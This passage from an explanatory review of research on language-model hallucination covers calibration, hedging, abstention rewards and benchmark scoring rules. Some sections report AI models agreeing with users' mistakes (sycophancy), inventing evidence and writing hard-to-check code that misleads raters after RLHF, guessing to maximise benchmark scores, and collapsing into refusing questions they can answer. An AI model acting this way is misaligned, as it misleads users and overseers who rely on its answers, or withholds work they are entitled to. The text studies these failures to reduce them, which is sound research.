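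Everyday hedges proved harder to teach. In *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), GPT-3 learned to add phrases like "I think" when its top answer had a low probability. It was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% when it didn't, so a hedge was only a weak sign that an answer was wrong. When it learned to add expressions of certainty instead, its accuracy was 79% with or without them, so they were no guide to whether an answer was right. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) uses a finer scale of 16 phrases, from "certain" through "chances are about even" to "impossible".

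In a longer answer, a hedge has to attach to the right claim. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) gives the example of an answer that calls Barack Obama an American politician and adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." It counts such an answer as faithful only if the firmness of each claim matches the model's confidence in it. A general warning at the end would fail this test. *UNCLE* (2025) tries to teach this skill through both fine-tuning and prompting, using pairs of answers to the same question, one fully confident and one with hedges.

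Fine-tuning aimed at calibration has also worked on a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in *Know When You're Wrong*.

### Inside the decision to answer

A model can learn to abstain selectively only if its internal activity differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues found activation patterns that indicated whether a name was familiar to a model. By changing these patterns, they could make a chat model refuse questions about well-known people or invent facts about unknown ones. The patterns were already present in the base model, so fine-tuning had apparently made use of them.

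Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how this works in one of its Claude models. By default, the model declines to answer, but recognising a name suppresses the refusal. The model can then hallucinate if the name is familiar but the fact isn't. This might be why DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. His name is on many research papers, which would make it familiar, but papers don't normally give their authors' birthdays.

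Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the same decision in ten fine-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, which either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. A model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention:

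Δ = highest answering score − highest abstaining score

Δ is the log-probability of the model's leading answering token minus that of its leading abstaining token. A positive Δ predicts that the model will answer rather than abstain, and the sign of Δ matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, which made the leading answering token about 26 times as likely as the leading abstaining one.

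Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models partly distinguished them from answerable ones. Going by the sign of Δ, the models still answered about 30% of the unanswerable questions and declined about 32% of the answerable ones. These are the two mistakes Schulman's argument describes, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't examine whether fine-tuning had caused them.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in a model. Components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining in later ones. The push towards answering built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. They conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because the push towards abstaining often comes too late and is too weak.

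Strengthening the abstaining components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised needless refusals from 32% to 42%. Even an extreme boost didn't eliminate the unsupported answers, whereas an extreme boost to the answering components eliminated nearly all needless refusals. Removing the components that supposedly favour answering made the models answer more often, which fits the account less well. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so their name describes only part of what they do.

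This account is almost the reverse of Anthropic's, in which the model refuses by default and familiarity switches the refusal off. Here the model tends to answer unless a later signal stops it. Both could be right, because a question with no answer can contain familiar names, which would suppress the refusal early on. Nguyen and colleagues don't test this, and they leave out wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, such as a person's birthday.

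They did show that the models had more information about whether to answer than they used. A small classifier that read the activity of these components cut needless refusals from 32% to 13% and raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81%. On two unseen datasets, it improved decisions by an average of seven percentage points. The classifier leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but it too had to learn from questions that people had already labelled as answerable or unanswerable.

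## Does training on human preferences make a model truthful or only convincing?

Preference training partly avoids the problem Schulman saw in example answers, because the model writes the answers and people only compare them. If a model makes up a title for the Han Solo film, a rater who knows the real title can reject the answer, but one who doesn't has to judge by something else, such as how sure the answer sounds.

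### How a vote becomes a reward

To turn comparisons into a training signal, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The reward model learns these scores by predicting raters' choices with the same kind of loss as a base model, so its loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often raters choose each answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the difference between two answers' rewards is the log odds that a person will prefer the first to the second.

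Suppose answer A says flatly that Australia's capital is Sydney, and answer B says that it is probably Canberra. If 60% of raters pick A, the best-fitting scores satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The gap would also be 0.41 if A were the right answer and 60% of raters picked it. Correctness affects the scores only through the raters' choices.

The language model then learns to write answers that score well. To keep it close to its earlier behaviour, developers subtract from the score a penalty for changing the probabilities of its answers, weighted by a number β. The ideal model's odds of giving A instead of B are then the original model's odds multiplied by e^(0.41/β). If β is 1, the odds rise by half. If β is 0.1, they rise about 58-fold, so a model that used to give A and B equally often would now choose A over B 98% of the time. A small β can therefore turn a mild preference among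 raters into a nearly fixed habit in the model. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) explains that DPO aims for the same ideal model.

### Evidence that it helps

Ouyang and colleagues used this method to make InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for fine-tuning GPT-3 and then ranked sets of four to nine model outputs. In tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The paper's introduction says that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers on TruthfulQA "about twice as often" as GPT-3. But the results section calls the improvements "small but significant", and one small version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT was also better at following an instruction to reply "I have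 no comment" when unsure.

This was progress, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rankings, because GPT-3 also hadn't been fine-tuned on the example answers. The researchers also prioritised helpfulness over truth in the rankings used for training, and asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

Tian and colleagues tried to train a model for truthfulness directly by replacing the human raters with an automated fact-checker. They had the model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims, and a smaller model checked every claim against Wikipedia. For each pair of biographies of the same person, they marked the one with the larger share of supported claims as preferred, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

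Another version didn't need Wikipedia. It turned each claim into a question and scored the claim by a model's semantic confidence, estimated from 20 answers. This method depends on the model being reasonably calibrated, and it would probably reward a misconception that the model repeats every time.

The table shows the average number of facts per answer when versions of Llama 2 7B wrote about people and medical conditions that were not in the training data. Meta trained Llama-2-Chat on ordinary human preferences.

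| Training | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical answers: right | Medical answers: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Pairs ranked by Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Pairs ranked by model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

In biographies, Llama-2-Chat made more true claims than the fine-tuned model, but also more false ones. Training on answers ranked by their agreement with Wikipedia reduced false claims by about 60% and still increased true ones. Ranking the answers by the model's confidence also removed many errors, but the model made slightly fewer true claims.

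A model might learn to exploit the automated checker instead of becoming more accurate, so Tian and colleagues also had people check some answers. In these checks, Llama 1's share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. However, all the models were small, and every subject had a Wikipedia page.

*FLAME* (2024) builds its factual pairs in the same way, from 4,950 biographies, but for general instructions it pairs the answers with the highest and lowest rewards. Ordinary DPO compares whole answers, so if a biography with eight true sentences and two false ones beats a worse one, it also trains the model towards the two false sentences. *Mask-DPO* (2025) instead scores each sentence, and the model learns only from the correct facts in the preferred answer and the incorrect content in the rejected one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware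 Preference Learning* (2026) uses true-or-false labels to correct pairs in which the preferred answer is the less factual one.

### The price of a hedge

Ordinary preference data tends to penalise expressions of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project with questions about capital cities. Each response was only the opening words of an answer, with no city named. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" scored −1.86.

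If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. Real raters had a much weaker preference. In the data used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked hedging without particularly liking emphasis. The reward model may have exaggerated their dislike of hedging, or it may have given odd scores to unfinished answers.

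Raters may also have rejected hedged answers because more of them were wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots to express their certainty on exam questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time. Even a rater who cared only about correctness would therefore reject more of the hedged answers.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ruled out this explanation for reward models by comparing two copies of each answer. They added a random high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy and a low one (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when raters had rejected the answer.

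The effect on trained models was less consistent. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, standard reinforcement learning reduced the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy on four of six question sets, probably because the model also got more answers right. The harm was clearer when the training prompts asked for a confidence score and the biased reward model graded the result. On one set of common-sense questions, the gap was 20.8 percentage points before reinforcement learning, 17.3 after the standard version, and 22.2 after the version that asked for confidence.

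Leng and colleagues then retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. This reduced the gap to 12.1 points. The method needs no answer key, but it teaches the language model to be confident about what raters like, which is not always true.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) later found the same bias in reward models, whose accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty. A correction based on a probe for hedging reduced the bias in every model tested, and the corrected models favoured hedges more strongly when their confidence in the answer was low.

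Losing hedges matters because people take a plain statement as a confident one. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on plain and emphatic answers about 90% of the time, but when an answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. In a longer game, one group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions, and another saw five hesitant right ones. On the later questions, where all the answers were well calibrated, the first group made the right decision 86% of the time and the second 98%, so the early overconfidence continued to harm people's decisions. Each group had only 25 people.

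### Agreeing with the user

A model can also win approval by agreeing with people, which makes it less truthful whenever they are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

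Another test used poems that the assistants could attribute correctly. When a user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath and asked for an analysis, an assistant would often go along with the mistake. A lack of knowledge can't explain these errors. They resemble the base model's error when it continues a mistaken forum post with "Sydney", and the two may have a common origin, since Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in a model before its reinforcement learning began.

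To see what raters reward, the researchers had GPT-4 assess 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used these features to predict which answers the raters chose. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. Raters were also more likely to prefer an answer if it was truthful.

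Researchers tested 266 misconceptions on the preference model (also called a reward model) used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure therefore reflects a preference for detailed, persuasive writing as well as for agreement.

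Human raters likewise became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and some found the wrong argument more convincing. Answers that agreed with a misconception weren't flattering the raters, because the misconception was the user's.

Optimizing against a preference model doesn't always increase sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one that the Claude 2 preference model scored highest, the assistant repeated users' mistakes less often. But some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

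*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the question with three preference datasets, including Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous chatbots. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. So the pressure to agree with false claims seems to come from particular kinds of comparison. Removing all agreement from the data would also remove much that is true.

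### When raters approve more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that higher approval from raters can be a poor sign of progress. The study tested two models, each with 7 billion weights, before and after RLHF. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. They earned more for correct judgements.

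The table shows how much approval rose and how often raters accepted wrong outputs, counting only tasks the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward learned from ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
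| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second case, raters misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. Raters used the full three minutes for both models' answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the one trained on human preferences did it more convincingly. When asked how a shift towards open-access journals would affect publishers, it defended the wrong option with invented economic statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The programming model trained on human preferences wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the raters thought of. In one case, only its program passed all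 of the rater's tests, though it passed just 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%.

Nobody had prompted or trained the models to deceive. A probe that had detected a sabotaged model almost perfectly did little better than guessing on these programs. That fits the failures of lie detectors described earlier, although the programming model may have had no internal signal that its code was wrong.

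The programming reward simulated raters' habits instead of using their actual choices, and both models are small by current standards. A larger model might gain more real skill from the same training, and might also write better arguments for its mistakes.

### What the judge can check

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for correct answers. Those models answered correctly more often and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve correctness, and the problem probably came from a reward that models could get without being right.

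Sharma and colleagues found a similar difference when they told a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 of its answers to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, the answer that the Claude 2 preference model ranked highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. When an ideal judge that always preferred the truth chose the answer instead, the figure was about 25%.

Checking facts takes time. Tian and colleagues cite professional fact-checkers who took about nine minutes to check one biography, three times as long as Wen's raters had for a question. Fact-checking programs are much cheaper, but they depend on a reliable source and can misjudge claims. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) combines several imperfect checks to label pairs of summaries. Summaries are relatively easy to check because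 the judge can compare them with the original text.

Raters' taste in style also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer gets 2.2 points for being right and 0.41 for being plain instead of hedged. A hedged right answer then beats a plain wrong one about 86% of the time. If raters can't check the claim, the right answer no longer gets its 2.2 points, and the plain wrong answer wins 60% of the time.

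Some of the bias towards style comes from the reward model rather than the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judgements of answers that differed in features such as jargon, vagueness and structure. The reward models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did, but their preference for well-structured answers was closer to people's. Collecting more votes might not correct this, but pairs of answers that differ only in style could reveal it, as the random confidence scores did.

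Being able to check answers doesn't by itself make hedging worthwhile. With the same invented numbers, when two answers are both wrong, the unhedged one scores 0.41 more, so an uncertain model does better by leaving out the hedge. *UltraFeedback* (2023), a large collection of GPT-4's judgements of model answers, assesses honesty using questions with reference answers, which make it easier to judge whether the expressed uncertainty fits the answer's accuracy. A reference answer shows that "probably Sydney" is wrong, but a single comparison can't show whether "probably" was the right degree of doubt, because that depends on how often the model's answers are right when they include "probably".

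## Can a reward be designed that makes admitting uncertainty pay?

A scoring rule can be designed so that a model scores best on average when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Most tests of language models use a cruder rule, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Under that rule, a random guess at Ines Halvorsen's birthday has a small chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none.

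Kalai and colleagues prove that under this rule abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right and so an expected score above zero. They also examined ten influential tests from popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may favour guessing, because its instructions give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains hallucinations.

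Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that teaches a model to abstain when unsure can appear to make the model worse.

### Charging for wrong answers

Some school exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

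p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if

p > L/(1 + L)

With L = 0, answering always has a higher expected score than abstaining. With L = 1, answering is better only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and with L = 3, only if it is more than 75% likely. A model that is 60% sure of "Canberra" can expect 0.6 points for answering when L = 0, 0.2 when L = 1 and −0.6 when L = 3, so it should abstain only in the last case.

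The choice of L can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI has published results for o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini on the factual questions in SimpleQA. The last three columns give the points each model would earn per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

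o4-mini wins if mistakes are free, but GPT-5-mini overtakes it as soon as a mistake costs more than about 0.04 points. GPT-5-mini still loses points at L = 1, because only 46% of the answers it gave were right. A model that never answered would score zero and beat them both.

Kalai and colleagues ran both models again and got similar results, with GPT-5-mini right on 16.0% of the questions and the older o4-mini on 20.6%. Then they told the models that only right answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, which had led earlier only because it guessed more often.

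### Stating the penalty in the question

No single value of L suits every question. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does little harm, but one about how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in each test question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and hold back when the penalty is high.

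They tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of late 2025. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which a model answers a question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the average score per question without and with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with L = 0 stated | Score with L = 1 stated |
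|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy even though it reduced their errors, but it improved every score under an open rubric. The small gains at L = 0 come from a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers because abstaining would be pointless.

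With a penalty of L = 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 even when the question didn't mention the penalty. Announcing the penalty lets the model adapt without the check, and GPT-5 then scored 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 adapted in the other direction, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question included an instruction to guess.

The models abstained more often as the penalty for mistakes rose, but not often enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check.

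Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users seldom state a penalty or a confidence threshold. A model could do well with open rubrics and still choose badly when someone asks about a drug dose without stating either. The three categories also leave no room for a useful hedge, such as "I would guess Canberra". Even so, some developers have begun to count errors against a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, uses a net score of 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

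### When training rewards only right answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the model's weights directly, often using the same right-or-wrong rule as the tests. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this affects a model's willingness to refuse. They trained four small models on competition mathematics and then gave them unanswerable questions. Some were mathematical problems from which another model had removed necessary information, and others were factual questions, such as where all the aliens are.

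This training lowered refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused at most 1% of the unanswerable questions in each of three test sets. One problem gave the average of a set of consecutive numbers after one was erased, but no longer said that the set began at 1. A trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and named one as the erased number.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Llama's refusal rates rose to 70–79%, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's rose from 2–9% to 85–99%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, still refused almost none of the unanswerable mathematical problems. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics usually fell by at most a few percentage points, though it fell by as much as ten on a set of 40 competition problems.

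All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the models would also refuse factual questions they could answer. The reward gives credit for a refusal only if the question has no answer. The question of when Ines Halvorsen was born has an answer, so a model that doesn't know it would still do better by guessing.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Developers can also cover gaps in a model's knowledge by using a three-way reward, with separate values for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount r for "I don't know". Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining if p, the probability of being right, is greater than (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options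 plus "I don't know" as a fifth. Each cell in the last two columns gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| r | Confidence needed | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When the reward for abstaining was r = −0.5, neither model abstained. Abstaining never scores better than guessing at that setting, because even a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time. At r = 0.3, Qwen abstained on 41% of the questions and got 82% of the others right. Before training, with the same option to abstain, it had got 65% of all questions right and 27% wrong, so training removed about as many right answers as wrong ones. Granite abstained on every question, although it got 47% right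 when it had no option to abstain. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

The same method failed in the opposite way on open-ended mathematics, where Granite's accuracy rose but it never learned to abstain. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, and before training Granite had said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of the problems. At that rate, with eight attempts per problem, an abstention would turn up in about one problem in 400.

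Fine-tuning the model on examples of abstention first made it abstain sometimes, which the reward could then reinforce. When Jha and colleagues labelled a random 30% of the examples "I don't know" and then used reinforcement learning with r = −0.5, Granite's wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and its right answers from 46% to 35%. Basing the labels on what the model had got wrong, as in R-Tuning, gave a worse result, with 34% wrong and only 21% right, although it should have worked better. Jha and colleagues think this was because such labels made up about 60% of the examples, which made the model abstain so often that reinforcement learning did not correct it.

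### How a penalty can silence a model

The threshold L/(1 + L) is the best policy for a model that can choose separately for each question. But training adjusts weights that many questions share, which can produce a very different policy. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how a model can end up refusing questions it can answer well.

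If answering every training question would lose points on average, a model can quickly reduce its losses by answering fewer questions of every kind, including easy ones. Its average reward then rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

Two forces might be expected to stop this slide: the reward for right answers, and the penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. Let a be the probability that the model answers. It depends on an internal score v through

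a = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

A small change in v changes a by a(1 − a) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Che and colleagues prove that the same factor multiplies both forces, so they weaken together when they are most needed.

They confirmed this by training a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 easy questions that were not in the training data fell from essentially 100% to less than 1%. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The probability did not fall when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so the penalties on those questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones.

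In a single run, a model with 7 billion weights also stopped answering within ten steps, but it started again after more than 6,000 steps. The problem may therefore be temporary, though few developers would wait that long for the model to recover.

Granite's behaviour mostly fits this account. It was right on 47% of the medical questions and declined to answer most or all of them when the reward required more than 50% confidence. Qwen3 was right on 67.5%, above every threshold in the table, and kept answering. However, a version of Granite first fine-tuned with R-Tuning labels still answered 93% of the questions at r = 0, so this condition doesn't always stop a model from answering.

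A common training method also distorts the penalty. It samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the spread. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. The answer's adjusted reward is 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether L is 1, 3 or 9. Once answers become this rare, the model is in effect training with L = 1, so the 75% threshold set by L = 3 drops to 50%. The model can then learn to answer questions on which the developer wanted it to abstain.

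Che and colleagues note that other researchers have reduced hallucinations with three-way rewards without causing runaway refusal. Those studies used L = 1, where this distortion has no effect, and their training questions may have been easy enough that answering gained points on average. Che and colleagues chose mixtures on which answering everything would lose points. They also limited the model's first token to answering or refusing, so they did not test free-form refusals.

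### Rewarding an accurate number

A model can also answer every question and state how sure it is, leaving the decision about whether to use the answer until later. This requires a reward for accurate confidence. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), introduced by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, uses the Brier score, a measure of forecasts from 1950. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence that the model states. The reward is

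c − (q − c)²

A right answer at 100% confidence earns 1, a wrong answer at 100% costs 1, and a wrong answer at 0% earns 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If "Canberra" has a 70% chance of being right, the model's expected reward is 0.49 if it reports 70% and 0.40 if it claims to be certain. If it chooses "Sydney", with a 30% chance, its expected reward is 0.09 even if it reports that chance accurately.

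A reward for accurate confidence alone would encourage bad answers, because a deliberately absurd answer given with 0% confidence is a perfect forecast. Most other measures of confidence need care too, even when combined with a reward for correctness. If the logarithmic loss from pretraining replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reported accurately, would earn an average of 0.6 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.673, or about −0.07. The absurd answer would score higher, at zero.

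Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions accompanied by several paragraphs of text, sometimes leaving out paragraphs needed for the answer. The table compares the result with ordinary right-or-wrong training. Calibration errors are in percentage points, and the last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
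|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

On familiar questions, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On other questions, ordinary training made calibration worse, while RLCR halved the original error. The remaining error of 21 points is still large, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

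Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to reason about its doubts lowered its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model had an error of 9 points even when it skipped that reasoning. A separate classifier that judged the conventional model's answers did almost as well as RLCR, with an error of 7 points on familiar questions and 24 on others, but it required running a second large model.

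Yu and colleagues found that after RLCR training, Llama 3.1 8B could state quite different confidence levels when giving the same answer. Their alternative rewards right answers for agreeing with the model's other attempts and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. The level of agreement serves as the confidence. Averaged over four question sets, this gave Llama a calibration error of 11 points, compared with 16 for RLCR. Like semantic confidence, though, this measure requires several answers to each question.

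Che and colleagues also recommend training the model to express confidence instead of abstaining. The model answers every training question, so it can't learn to abstain, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers only once the model is in use. They also advise giving correctness more weight than RLCR does. RLCR's expected reward is p², where p is the chance of a right answer. Raising p from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to that reward, so training only weakly rewards improvement on hard questions. Doubling the weight on correctness changes the expected reward to p + p², and the same improvement then adds 0.11.

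With this reward, the 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. But the researchers used a probe to read its confidence from its activations. They didn't test whether the model could state its confidence in words, and they cite evidence that stated confidence follows a model's commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness. *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses confidence stated during the reasoning, keeps the original combination of correctness and Brier score.

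A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 14B. The paper tested three changes to the reinforcement learning, including making the penalty match the confidence threshold in the prompt, but none gave a consistent gain. The runs used only 504 questions, so longer training might have worked better.

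The selector did better on TriviaQA. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own judgement of its answers, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the share of wrong answers among them from 23.0% to 14.5%. It also beat the filter on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, but its average score there was below zero, so showing no answers would have been better.

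### What current hallucination scores mean

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions in business, law, health, science and other fields. The benchmark is meant to measure both how much a model can recall and whether it abstains when it doesn't know (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to L = 1. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

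Scores have since risen sharply. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The best score in an earlier group of models was 13, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Removing them lowered most models' scores, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

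The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

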